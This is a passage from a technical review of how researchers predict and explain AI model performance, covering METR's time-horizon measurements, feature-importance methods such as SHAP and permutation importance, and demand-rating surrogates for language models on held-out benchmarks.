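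This is decent evidence that messiness matters, but the size of the effect is less certain. The researchers chose properties they expected to trouble current models, which they acknowledge could exaggerate the relationship. The tasks were also fairly tidy. They had an average of 3.2 of these properties and a maximum of 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

In one small experiment, a change that slowed people down unexpectedly helped OpenAI's o1. The task was to find a fact in a folder of documents, and the researchers made it messier by giving the files and folders meaningless names. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original prompt mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it because the document used a slightly different name, and guessed.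 The new prompt didn't mention the name, so o1 searched more broadly.

### Objections to using human time

How long a task takes a human depends on who does it. On issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. One issue that the agents almost never solved took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. The reason may be that contractors and agents were both unfamiliar with the code, although Kwa and colleagues noticed that the two groups struggled in different ways.

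The measured times are also noisy. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When a task has no successful attempt, staff estimate the time, typically to within a factor of four. Using only successful attempts adds a bias, because people who would have needed longest often give up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but changes the rate at which they double by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend across models therefore seems robust to this bias, but human time is still an imprecise feature for any one task.

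*How to game the METR plot* raises a further objection, that a few long tasks have too much influence, and also questions the logistic curve. METR's own checks partly support both points. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because this removed a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. When METR assumed that the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these hypothetical results were better than the real ones. This happens because failures on easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallower, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks.

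METR replies that reasonable alternative curves mostly give results within its published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The critics are right about the individual horizons, but METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty, and a different curve wouldn't reduce it.

### What the 2026 data add

METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on these tasks. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to log human time with a flexible curve that can only rise, and estimated a separate difficulty for each task, which can lie above or below the curve.

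The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so within this range a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for the models. Outside it, difficulty rises almost in a straight line. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new models predicted results on held-out families of tasks better than the straight line did on all twelve measures.

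Nguyen and Fithian don't establish why the curve is flat. One possible reason is that the recorded time partly measures overhead rather than the difficulty of the work. In recordings that Kwa and colleagues reviewed, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The earlier tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical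 arguments. Length alone explains these failures poorly, since the same models do well on long coding tasks that a program can check.

OpenAI's figures on its own research work also show lower success on longer tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports estimated success rates of 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight. Doubling the length thus cut the odds of success by more than a third, slightly less than METR's curves would suggest. The type of work made a much larger difference than a doubling of its length, with success rates ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing software that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such company data to argue that real work is messier than METR's tasks and that horizons on it are far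 shorter.

### Image segmentation

An influential line of work in vision predicts errors from a different kind of information. A segmentation network assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The usual score for a region is its intersection over union, which is the number of pixels shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the number in at least one of them. If a network marks 80 pixels as a pedestrian, the real pedestrian covers 100, and 60 pixels overlap, the score is 60 / 120, or 0.5.

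In *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann and colleagues used linear regression to predict this score for each region and logistic regression to predict whether the region overlapped with a real object at all. Later related work also used gradient boosting. The main predictors measure how uncertain the network is about each pixel, for example how close the probability of the second most likely class is to that of the first. The regressions use the averages of these values over the region, along with its size and shape.

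All of these predictors come from the network's output. Even size and shape are measured on the region the network predicted, not the true region in the scene. So none of the predictors is a feature in the sense used for the maths and software studies. The method was designed to flag doubtful regions while a car is driving, and it can do that. But the finding that regions with uncertain pixels are often wrong is about the network's confidence, not about what makes a street scene hard. The method also can't flag a pedestrian the network misses entirely, because there is no region to score.

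An explanation based on the input would use properties such as the scene's brightness, an object's distance or how much of the object is hidden. These might well predict performance less accurately than the network's own uncertainty does, but they could show that a system fails at night.

### Which findings recur?

The clearest recurring finding is that inputs requiring more work are harder. It appears in the operation counts of GSM8K solutions, in the chained problems, in METR's human times and in OpenAI's figures. The strength of the relationship doesn't carry over from one study to another, because it depends on the range of inputs. GSM8K problems need between two and eight steps, while METR's tasks range from seconds to 30 hours. A feature that varies more will usually explain more of the variance in performance, even if its effect is no stronger. If METR had tested only tasks of 2 to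 30 minutes, human time would have looked almost useless for predicting performance.

METR's data also suggest that task length affects different models in much the same way. METR found that curves with one slope for all models predicted held-out task families better than curves with a separate slope for each. This fits the assumption in Fischer's model that each property adds the same difficulty for everyone. The GSM8K results fit that assumption less well, because the most useful group of features differed between networks.

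The time a task takes humans doesn't always predict AI success well. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies in which the two were only weakly related, one on understanding videos and another on a broad range of tasks from the labour market. The effect of wording also varies by dataset. Longer questions were harder in GSM8K but less risky overall in Watson and colleagues' data.

An operation count measures a property of the problem that could plausibly cause errors, whereas human time combines everything that slows a person down, including calculation, unfamiliar code and reading the instructions. Human time predicts a network's success over a far wider range of tasks, but explaining why a network fails a particular four-hour task requires more specific features.

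## What do coefficients and feature importances tell us?

Even when a surrogate predicts the score well, we may not know which features its predictions depend on. In a small regression, the coefficients show this directly. A forest has no coefficients, so researchers calculate summaries called feature importances, and different kinds measure different things.

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Standardised coefficient | How far does the prediction move when this feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same? |
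| Impurity importance | How much did splits on this feature help to separate successes from failures while the trees grew? |
| Permutation importance | How much worse does the surrogate predict when someone shuffles this feature's values? |
| Partial dependence | What would the surrogate predict on average if every instance had this value of the feature? |
| SHAP value | How much of the gap between this prediction and the average prediction is due to this feature? |

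### Coefficients

In the invented logistic regression from earlier, each step lowers the log-odds of success by 0.5, and needing an outside fact lowers them by 1.0. These raw coefficients depend on the units. Counting steps in pairs, for example, would double the coefficient for steps. Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its feature removes the units. If the step count has a standard deviation of 3, and a fifth of the questions need an outside fact (a standard deviation of 0.4), the standardised coefficients are −1.5 and −0.4. Needing an outside fact still lowers the log-odds as much as two steps do, but steps account for more of the variation in this test because the step count varies more.

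On another test, where the step count has a standard deviation of only 1, the standardised coefficient for steps would be −0.5 for the same network. Tešić and colleagues object that coefficients depend on the mix of test instances, and this objection applies to standardised coefficients even when the formula is exactly right. Standardised coefficients are useful for comparing features within one test, and raw coefficients for comparing tests.

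### Impurity importance

The other measures are easiest to compare on the invented network that succeeds on 30% of long questions that need an outside fact and 90% of all other questions. The test has equal numbers of all four types of question, and the surrogate is the three-leaf tree.

A feature's importance is the total fall in average impurity from its splits. It is 0.045 for the outside fact and 0.09 for length, even though the two properties play identical roles in the data. If the tree had split on length first, the two numbers would swap.

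A forest evens this out by averaging over many trees, but another bias remains. Hooker and Mentch (2019) note in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that the measure can favour features with more possible cut-offs. A word count has dozens of possible cut-offs and a yes-or-no feature has only one, so the word count has more chances to fit noise.

Boosting software often reports the average improvement per split instead of the total. *Generating Multiple-Choice Knowledge Questions with Interpretable Difficulty Estimation* (2026) uses this average to explain predictions of question difficulty. A feature that the trees used in one split with a large improvement can then rank above a feature they used in hundreds of splits with smaller improvements.

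### Permutation importance

To calculate permutation importance, a researcher shuffles one feature's column, leaves everything else in place, and runs the fitted surrogate again:

importance = error after shuffling − error before shuffling

In the example, the tree's Brier score is 0.12 before shuffling. Shuffling the outside-fact column gives half of the long questions the wrong value, and the predictions for those questions are then off by 60 percentage points. The Brier score rises to 0.21, so the feature's importance is 0.09. Length has the same importance because the two features play equal roles. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses the ratio of the two errors instead of the difference, which gives 1.75 here. A ratio of 1 means that the surrogate doesn't rely on the feature.

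These importances aren't shares of the fit. The tree's R² is 0.36, and shuffling either of the two features lowers it by 0.48, to −0.12. Both drops include the full effect of the interaction between the features, because shuffling either one removes it.

Permutation importance also depends on the mix of instances. If only a tenth of the questions were long, the importance would be 0.018 for the outside fact and 0.032 for length, although the network's success rate on each type of question would be the same.

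Feature importances need to be calculated on held-out data, because features consisting of random noise can look important on the data used for fitting. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) cites a demonstration of this.

### Partial dependence

Partial dependence shows the direction and shape of a feature's effect, which an importance score doesn't. To compute this, the researcher sets the feature to one value for every instance, averages the simple model's predictions, and repeats the process for other values. In the example, the average prediction is 90% if no question needs an outside fact and 60% if all of them do.

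The 30-point drop is an average, since an outside fact has no effect on short questions but lowers performance by 60 points on long ones. Hall recommends plotting a separate line for each instance alongside the average. Here, half of the lines would be flat and half would fall steeply, a divergence that often indicates an interaction. He also suggests comparing the plot with a histogram of the feature to find the parts of the curve that only a few instances support.

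### SHAP values

SHAP values divide a single prediction among the features. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's payoff among its members. One starts from the average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes each time. These changes depend on the order, so a feature's SHAP value is the average change it produces over all possible orders. The SHAP values and the average prediction add up to the prediction being explained.

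For a long question that needs an outside fact, the tree predicts 30%, which is 45 points below its average of 75%. If we account for the need for an outside fact first, the prediction falls to 60%, the average over short and long questions that need one. Accounting for length then lowers it to 30%. This order attributes −15 points to the outside fact and −30 to length. The opposite order swaps these values, so averaging the two orders gives each feature a SHAP value of −22.5 points.

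For a short question that needs an outside fact, the prediction is 90%. The SHAP values are +22.5 points for being short and −7.5 points for needing the fact, even though needing a fact doesn't lower the prediction for short questions. The second value is negative because SHAP starts from the average prediction, not from the prediction for a short question that doesn't need an outside fact. So a SHAP value doesn't measure how the prediction would change if someone removed the feature from that question.

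A feature's overall SHAP importance is usually its average absolute SHAP value across instances, which is 15 points for both features here. This measure uses only the surrogate's predictions, whereas permutation importance also uses the actual scores. *OTCliM* (2024), a study that predicts atmospheric turbulence, points out that SHAP values explain the model's prediction, not the true value. A surrogate that has learned noise can therefore give a useless feature a large SHAP value.

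### When two features carry the same information

Long questions tend to need more steps, so these two features often rise together. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9, and the best surrogate for a score with a variance of 1 is 0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂. Its R² is 0.34. The measures then give very different impressions of x₁ (x₂ would get the same values):

| Reading | Value |
|---|---|
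| Coefficient of x₁ | 0.30 |
| Fall in R² after shuffling x₁ | 0.18 |
| Fall in R² after shuffling x₁ only among instances with the same x₂ | 0.03 |
| Fall in R² after refitting without x₁ | 0.02 |
| Fall in R² after refitting without x₁ and x₂ | 0.34 |

The figures for shuffling and for refitting without x₁ follow from results that Hooker and Mentch prove for linear regression. With squared error, shuffling a feature with coefficient b raises the error by 2b² times the feature's variance. Shuffling it only among instances with equal values of the other features raises the error by 2b² times the variance that remains within those groups. Here, that remaining variance is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. Refitting without the feature raises the error by half as much as this restricted shuffling does.

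The coefficient is also uncertain. If we accept any surrogate whose R² is within 0.01 of the best, the coefficient of x₁ can be anywhere between 0.07 and 0.53, with the coefficient of x₂ changing to compensate. If x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated, the range would be 0.20 to 0.40. A slightly different sample can therefore change which feature seems more important, while the fit stays almost the same.

Boosted trees have the same problem. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how it arises. When two features carry nearly the same signal, tiny numerical differences determine which one the first tree uses. That tree removes part of the shared signal from the remaining errors, which leaves less for the other feature to explain. Changing the random seed or the learning rate can swap the two features in a SHAP ranking without meaningfully changing accuracy.

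*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also proves that when features are so closely related that equally valid fits rank them in opposite orders, any method must change its ranking from fit to fit, rank the features wrongly for some fits, or declare a tie.

### Shuffling creates inputs that never occur

If questions with more steps also tend to have more words, shuffling the step count produces 15-word questions with twelve steps. The surrogate was fitted to no such questions, so it has to extrapolate, and those predictions affect the importance score. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a medical model that includes sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men.

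They tested the effect with simulated data, in which a known linear formula determined the outcome from ten features. The first five features had equal coefficients. When all the features were independent, linear regression, random forests and small neural networks all ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above a feature with a larger one. Only the linear regression kept the correct order, because its formula still holds in regions without data, where a forest predicts by averaging distant instances.

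A linear model's coefficients and feature importances can mislead if the model has the wrong terms. Ewald and colleagues fitted a regression that included products of features to data in which x₁ and x₂ were almost identical and unrelated to the outcome. The fitted formula contained 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. These terms nearly cancel on unshuffled data, and the regression's R² on test data was above 0.99. Shuffling x₁ stops them from cancelling, so x₁ appears important even though it is unrelated to the outcome.

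SHAP calculations can also produce impossible inputs, because they combine feature values from different instances. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give an extreme example from a dataset of Boston house prices. A regression with products of features predicted a value of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars) for one house, but the SHAP value of the property-tax rate was 448. Some of the predictions used to calculate that SHAP value were close to −1,000. The regression had an R² of 0.92 on test data, the best of the three models they compared. The random forest, another of the three, was much less affected. Checking a surrogate's predictions on shuffled data is therefore more important when the surrogate is a regression that includes products.

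### Equally good surrogates with different stories

Several surrogates can fit equally well even when no two features are nearly identical. Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same incident. With 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 possible five-variable regressions, and usually many have an error within 1% of the lowest. In his three examples of such equations, only one variable appears more than once, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. In his experiments with decision trees, removing a random 2–3% of the data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same test error.

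Noise makes the problem worse. *VAR* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that noisy data lead to large sets of almost equally good models. Scores from single right-or-wrong runs are noisy, so averaging several runs per question should also make the explanation less arbitrary.

A feature importance calculated from one surrogate describes only that surrogate, and another with the same R² might not use the feature at all. In the GSM8K study, for example, the number of noun phrases ranked first in importance, but a surrogate that used the length of the question instead might have predicted about as well.

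### Explaining an essay scorer

Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, checked the fit of their surrogates before interpreting any importances. They studied six versions of DeBERTa, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models), trained to score school essays. Each version covered one combination of three writing tasks and two traits (Expression and Conventions). About 12,700 pupils answered each task.

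The surrogates predicted the score DeBERTa would give, not whether that score was right, so they are output surrogates. But the methods for interpreting them are the same as for performance surrogates. Hemenway and Wolfe described each essay by 61 features and compared four approaches. Three condensed the features into a few summary scores for a linear regression, and the fourth gave all 61 to a random forest.

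| Surrogate | R² across the six networks | Data used for R² |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on six groups chosen from theory | 0.33–0.57 | In-sample |
| Regression on clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 | In-sample |
| Regression on statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 | In-sample |
| Random forest on the individual features | 0.81–0.95 | Held-out |

The forest fitted best for all six networks, even though it was scored on held-out data and the regressions were scored in-sample, which favours the regressions. That advantage is tiny, because a regression with at most ten terms can't adapt much to chance patterns in 12,700 essays. A more serious problem is that nobody fitted a linear regression to all 61 features. The forest may have done better because it can represent curves and interactions, or only because it had more detailed information. Hemenway and Wolfe acknowledge that they can't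 tell which.

The feature with the largest SHAP values was "cohesion strength" for all six networks. Hemenway and Wolfe stress that this describes the forest, not the networks. The forest fails to explain between 5% and 19% of the variance in DeBERTa's scores, and even a forest that reproduced the scores perfectly could compute them differently from the network. Despite its name, cohesion strength combines word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences, so its high rank may partly reflect essay length. Another feature, labelled average word frequency, was calculated from word length.

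Features for grammar and mechanics ranked low even for the networks that score Conventions, possibly because these networks respond to general writing quality instead of grammar. However, the grammar features came from a few simple rules that miss many errors, so they would rank low even if DeBERTa were very sensitive to grammar. Better grammar features are needed before the low rank can count as evidence that the networks ignore grammar.

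*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applies SHAP to something closer to a performance surrogate, which predicts how well a language model's essay scores agree with human scores. Its 33 inputs include the language model's name, family and size. The name determines the other two, so SHAP divides importance among the three largely arbitrarily, and only their combined importance is meaningful.

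### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to treat correlated features as a group and shuffle or remove them together. In the example with x₁ and x₂, removing both lowers R² by 0.34, which correctly measures the pair's contribution. It doesn't show which of the two matters, and the researcher has to decide how strong a correlation justifies a group. Features can be grouped after the model is fitted. The cluster regressions in the essay study instead averaged each group's features before fitting, which may have discarded useful information.

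Refitting without a feature avoids impossible inputs, but it makes each of two correlated features look almost useless, because the refitted surrogate can use the other one instead. A second number, the R² of a surrogate that uses only that feature, helps to reveal this. For x₁, the two numbers are 0.02 and 0.32, so x₁ is informative but replaceable. Hooker and Mentch found a similar case in bicycle rental data, where temperature appeared important after ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after refitting, presumably because features such as the season carry much of the same information.

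Restricted shuffling swaps values only between instances with similar values of the other features. This requires a model of how the features are related, and the result can depend heavily on that model. In the house-price regression, ordinary shuffling gave one land-use feature an importance of about 220, more than twice the variance of the house prices. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two restricted methods, which reduced it to 0.72 and 54. These values are too far apart to establish how important the feature is.

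Another check is to refit the surrogate on resampled data, and with other types of model, and see whether the same features stay at the top. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) did this for models that predict how goods travel from 47 features. Between retrained versions of a small neural network, the top-five lists had an average overlap of 0.38 (features on both lists divided by features on either), so they typically shared two or three features. The overlap was 0.80 and 0.76 for two tree-based models. The leading features differed substantially between types of model, even though the models' accuracies were within four percentage points. The correlations between their full rankings were high, from 0.83 to 0.98, mainly because most features barely mattered in any of the models, so it is better to compare the top of the rankings.

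Averaging importances over many varied surrogates makes them more stable, because arbitrary choices cancel out. Two interchangeable features then get about equal importance, which correctly reflects that either could replace the other but doesn't identify which one the network responds to. A stable ranking can also be wrong. If every surrogate uses the same badly measured feature, averaging won't remove the resulting error.

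Finally, a researcher can report a range for a feature's importance instead of a single value. Fisher and colleagues take all the models of one type that predict almost as well as a reference model, and report the feature's lowest and highest importance among them. They applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. No model that imitated its scores well relied mainly on race, sex or features closely related to them, so they concluded that COMPAS probably doesn't either. This assumes at least one of the models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

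The range depends on the type of model and on how much extra error the researcher tolerates. For complex models, nobody has a reliable way to calculate it. The range can also change with the sample. To deal with this, *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) repeats the analysis on resampled data and reports how often each importance value occurs among the good models. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the range will often be wide, and only new test questions that vary one feature while holding the other fixed can narrow it much.

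## Does the explanation hold on tasks the simple model has not seen?

A simple model that has learned only how hard each benchmark is can predict the network's performance well on a random split, but not on a new benchmark. Testing on held-out tasks and benchmarks is therefore stricter.

*The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection* (Petelin and Cenikj, 2025) examines surrogates that choose between optimisation algorithms. Studies of these surrogates often test them on new variants of functions that also appear in the fitting data. With this split, even features that carry no useful information can give high accuracy.

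Surrogates for language models have had similar trouble. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) fitted one surrogate to the results of many language models, so that a new model needed only a short test. Its predictions worked for new questions from the same sources but got worse on questions from other sources. Zhou and colleagues cite the paper as one of several studies whose surrogates transferred poorly.

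In their own study, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, they try to fix this with features that mean the same thing in every benchmark. The study came out as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. A different group, also cited as Zhou and colleagues, studied repeated runs on programming problems.

### Rating questions on general scales

The surrogates use 19 features. Eighteen are demand levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+. The last, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess is wrong, so a question with four equally plausible options scores 75.

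| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
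| Extraneous (3) | Atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere); volume (how long a competent person would need); unguessability |

A task can rate high on one demand scale and zero on another. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

To make the levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues used a common rule of thumb. For a level-3 question, it should take a random group of about 1,000 people to be 95% sure that at least one of them answers correctly, which means that about three people in a thousand can answer it. For level 4, it should take 10,000. The researchers left calibrating the levels against real success rates to later work. The calibration doesn't matter for a random forest, which uses only the order of the levels, but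 the ability scores described below treat the steps between levels as equal.

The questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which the researchers took from nine papers. They started with 21,996 questions and kept 16,108. They removed questions that GPT-4o flagged for wrong answer keys, subjectivity or ambiguity, and questions where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. Fifteen language models answered the rest. In a manual check of 100 grades, 98 were right.

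GPT-4o also rated the demands, one rubric at a time. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions per scale, three people to a question, and settled large disagreements in a meeting. The researchers measured agreement with an index that is 1 when ratings are identical and 0 when they are as scattered as random ratings. The index averaged 0.86 between GPT-4o and the human consensus, which corresponds to a typical gap of roughly one level. Before their meeting, the human raters agreed with each other slightly less than that (0.83).

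This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as the people who wrote them would, but weaker evidence that outsiders would read them the same way. The index measures how close two sets of ratings are, not whether they rank the questions in the same order, so it can be high for a scale that gives most questions the same level.

### Characteristic curves and ability scores

The study uses the ratings to fit surrogates and to describe each language model by 18 ability scores, one per demand.

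An ability score comes from a characteristic curve, which plots a model's success rate against the level of one demand. Most questions make several demands at once, so a failure on a question with level-2 natural science and level-5 logic says little about natural science. The researchers therefore count a question at level 2 of a scale only if none of its other demands exceeds 2. For natural sciences, this leaves about 3,800 of the 16,108 questions. They then fit a falling logistic curve to the success rates:

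p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(x − a)))

Here x is the demand level, a is the level at which the model succeeds half the time, and k is how steeply success falls. The ability score is the area under the curve from level 0 upwards:

area = ln(1 + exp(ka)) / k

When ka is large, the area is almost exactly a, the halfway point. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, so it should answer about half the questions at that level correctly. For weak models, the two differ. With k = 1 and a = 0.5, the area is 0.97. The researchers prefer the area because it can't be negative.

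An ability score is less sensitive to the mix of questions than average accuracy. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the natural-science selection correctly. Repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't change.

Zhou and colleagues go too far when they call the scores completely independent of other tasks. A level-4 science question counts toward the success rate at level 4 whether its logical demand is 0 or 4, and a benchmark full of questions with a logical demand of 4 would lower that rate. They acknowledge in the paper's supplement that the selection rule makes the curves depend on how the demands correlate in the test.

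Scores above 5 need particular caution because they depend heavily on an assumption. The rubrics stop at 5+, so the researchers determine the rest of the curve by assuming that success falls to 0 at level 20, and they give this assumed point half of the total weight in the fit. The strongest models score above 5 on several abilities.

Within the range of the data, the profiles are informative. Knowledge scores rise mainly with a model's size. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1, score higher in logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. The last result rests on only about 300 questions.

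The supplement also tests whether the ability scores can predict success without fitting a surrogate. For each demand, it subtracts the demand level from the model's ability and applies the standard logistic function. It then combines the 18 results and the chance of guessing correctly, g, into a generalised mean:

prediction = [(s₁ʳ + s₂ʳ + … + s₁₈ʳ + gʳ) / 19]^(1/r)

A lower r gives more influence to the demand the model is least able to meet. The best of three settings, r = 0.25, gave an average AUROC of 0.757, so the profiles carry information about single questions. The probabilities were poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.106.

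### Results on new tasks and benchmarks

For the main predictions, the researchers fitted a separate random forest to the 19 features for each language model. They compared these forests with two surrogates that people can't interpret. One is a forest that uses word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the words in the question. The other is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained further to predict success from the question's text.

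The table gives the average AUROC over the fifteen models, with the calibration error (ECE) in brackets. The figures come from the preprint. Those for the demand ratings are not substantially different in the Nature version (0.838, 0.811 and 0.747).

| Surrogate | Random split | Left-out tasks | Left-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest on demand ratings | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
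| Forest on word embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
| Fine-tuned 8B language model | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |

The readable features do as well as the fine-tuned language model on a random split and clearly better on new benchmarks. The forest takes about four seconds to fit on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuning took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. This comparison leaves out the work of producing the ratings, which the forest needs to make a prediction for each new question.

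The word embeddings resemble the router described earlier, which stopped helping once its own benchmark was missing from the data. Their average AUROC of 0.480 is worse than guessing, and for GPT-4o it is only 0.398. These low scores may partly be an artefact. When a hard benchmark is left out, the remaining data have a higher success rate, so an uninformed surrogate predicts more success on the hard questions. If the AUROC pools several left-out benchmarks, such a surrogate scores below 0.5. The averages also weight each language model by its accuracy. With equal weights, the embeddings would score 0.52 and the demand ratings 0.74.

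On the random split, pooling benchmarks can inflate the AUROC, just as it inflates R². GPT-4o's accuracy on the twenty benchmarks ranges from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on date arithmetic. If every benchmark had the same number of questions, a surrogate that used only each benchmark's average accuracy would have an AUROC of about 0.81 for GPT-4o. The demand ratings reach 0.882, so they improve on the averages, but most of their advantage over guessing could come from separating hard benchmarks from easy ones.

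The surrogate is not given the average for a left-out benchmark. Predicting from the ratings that an unfamiliar benchmark is hard is a real success, but it differs from predicting which of the benchmark's questions are hard. An AUROC calculated within each left-out benchmark would measure how well the surrogate predicts the difficulty of individual questions.

The calibration error has a similar limitation. If a surrogate predicts 70% for two new benchmarks of equal size and the true rates are 90% and 50%, the errors cancel when the benchmarks share a bin. An error of 0.037 is therefore good evidence that the predictions are about right on average across new benchmarks, but the prediction for any one benchmark could be much further off.

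Some of the left-out benchmarks also resemble ones that remain in the fitting data. Six of the twenty concern reasoning about time, and several others are entrance or professional examinations. Leaving out everything from one of the nine source papers would be a harder test. The researchers tested the differences between surrogates for significance over ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, but repeating the split doesn't increase the number of benchmarks beyond twenty.

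### Which features are responsible?

Zhou and colleagues refitted the surrogates with fewer features, and also with a logistic regression instead of a forest. The last row below comes from a separate comparison, in which GPT-4o simply rated how difficult each question was from 1 to 5. (The supplement seems to have swapped the labels "task" and "benchmark" for that comparison. The table here assigns the figures by the main results printed beside them.)

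| Surrogate | Random split | Left-out tasks | Left-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, all 19 features | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Logistic regression, all 19 features | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Forest, 11 broader features | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Forest, six most important features | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Forest, without the three extraneous features | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Forest, only the three extraneous features | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
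| Forest, one overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

Atypicality, volume and unguessability describe how a benchmark presents its questions more than what the questions are about. A surrogate fitted to these three properties alone scores 0.742 on the random split, achieving about 70% of the full surrogate's advantage over guessing (0.242 of 0.339). The researchers conclude that these properties predict a large proportion of success and failure, and that benchmark designers should control them.

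But removing all three lowers the AUROC by only 0.012, because the other sixteen features carry nearly the same information. So, as with the two correlated features in the previous section, no single number gives the share due to format.

The word "format" also describes volume and atypicality only loosely. Hard questions tend to take longer, so volume partly measures the work a question requires, and in the study's data both features correlate strongly with the ability demands. Only unguessability clearly belongs to the format, and it ranks second in importance among all 19 features. A surrogate meant for prediction can reasonably use it, since guessing is easier on any multiple-choice test, including a new one, but in an explanation it counts as a nuisance feature.

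For GPT-4o, the three extraneous features give an AUROC of 0.809 on the random split, about the same as the value calculated for a surrogate that uses only each benchmark's average. The features may mainly indicate which benchmark a question comes from, since questions from one benchmark tend to be similar in length and number of options. On left-out benchmarks, the features' average AUROC over all models falls by 0.098.

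The six most important features are unguessability, knowing what one knows, formal-science knowledge, learning and abstraction, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. On new benchmarks, a surrogate using only these six does almost as well as one using all 19 (0.742 against 0.747). The researchers chose the six by their importance on this same battery, so the comparison is slightly biased in their favor. They also warn that a different six may be best for other benchmarks, which is a fair reason to keep rating all 19. Still, the results on new benchmarks give little evidence that the surrogate needs 19 separate features.

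The single difficulty rating scores 0.110 lower than the full set of 19 features on the random split. On new benchmarks the gap shrinks to 0.048, because the single rating loses only 0.030 while the full set loses 0.092. For two of the fifteen models, the larger distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, the single rating does slightly better than the full set on new benchmarks (0.703 against 0.691, and 0.710 against 0.703). So a good part of what transfers is information about a question's general difficulty, though the detailed demands add to it for most models.

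### Does the forest beat a readable regression?

On the random split, the forest outperforms logistic regression by 0.038, probably because it captures interactions or nonlinear effects, which the regression had no terms for.

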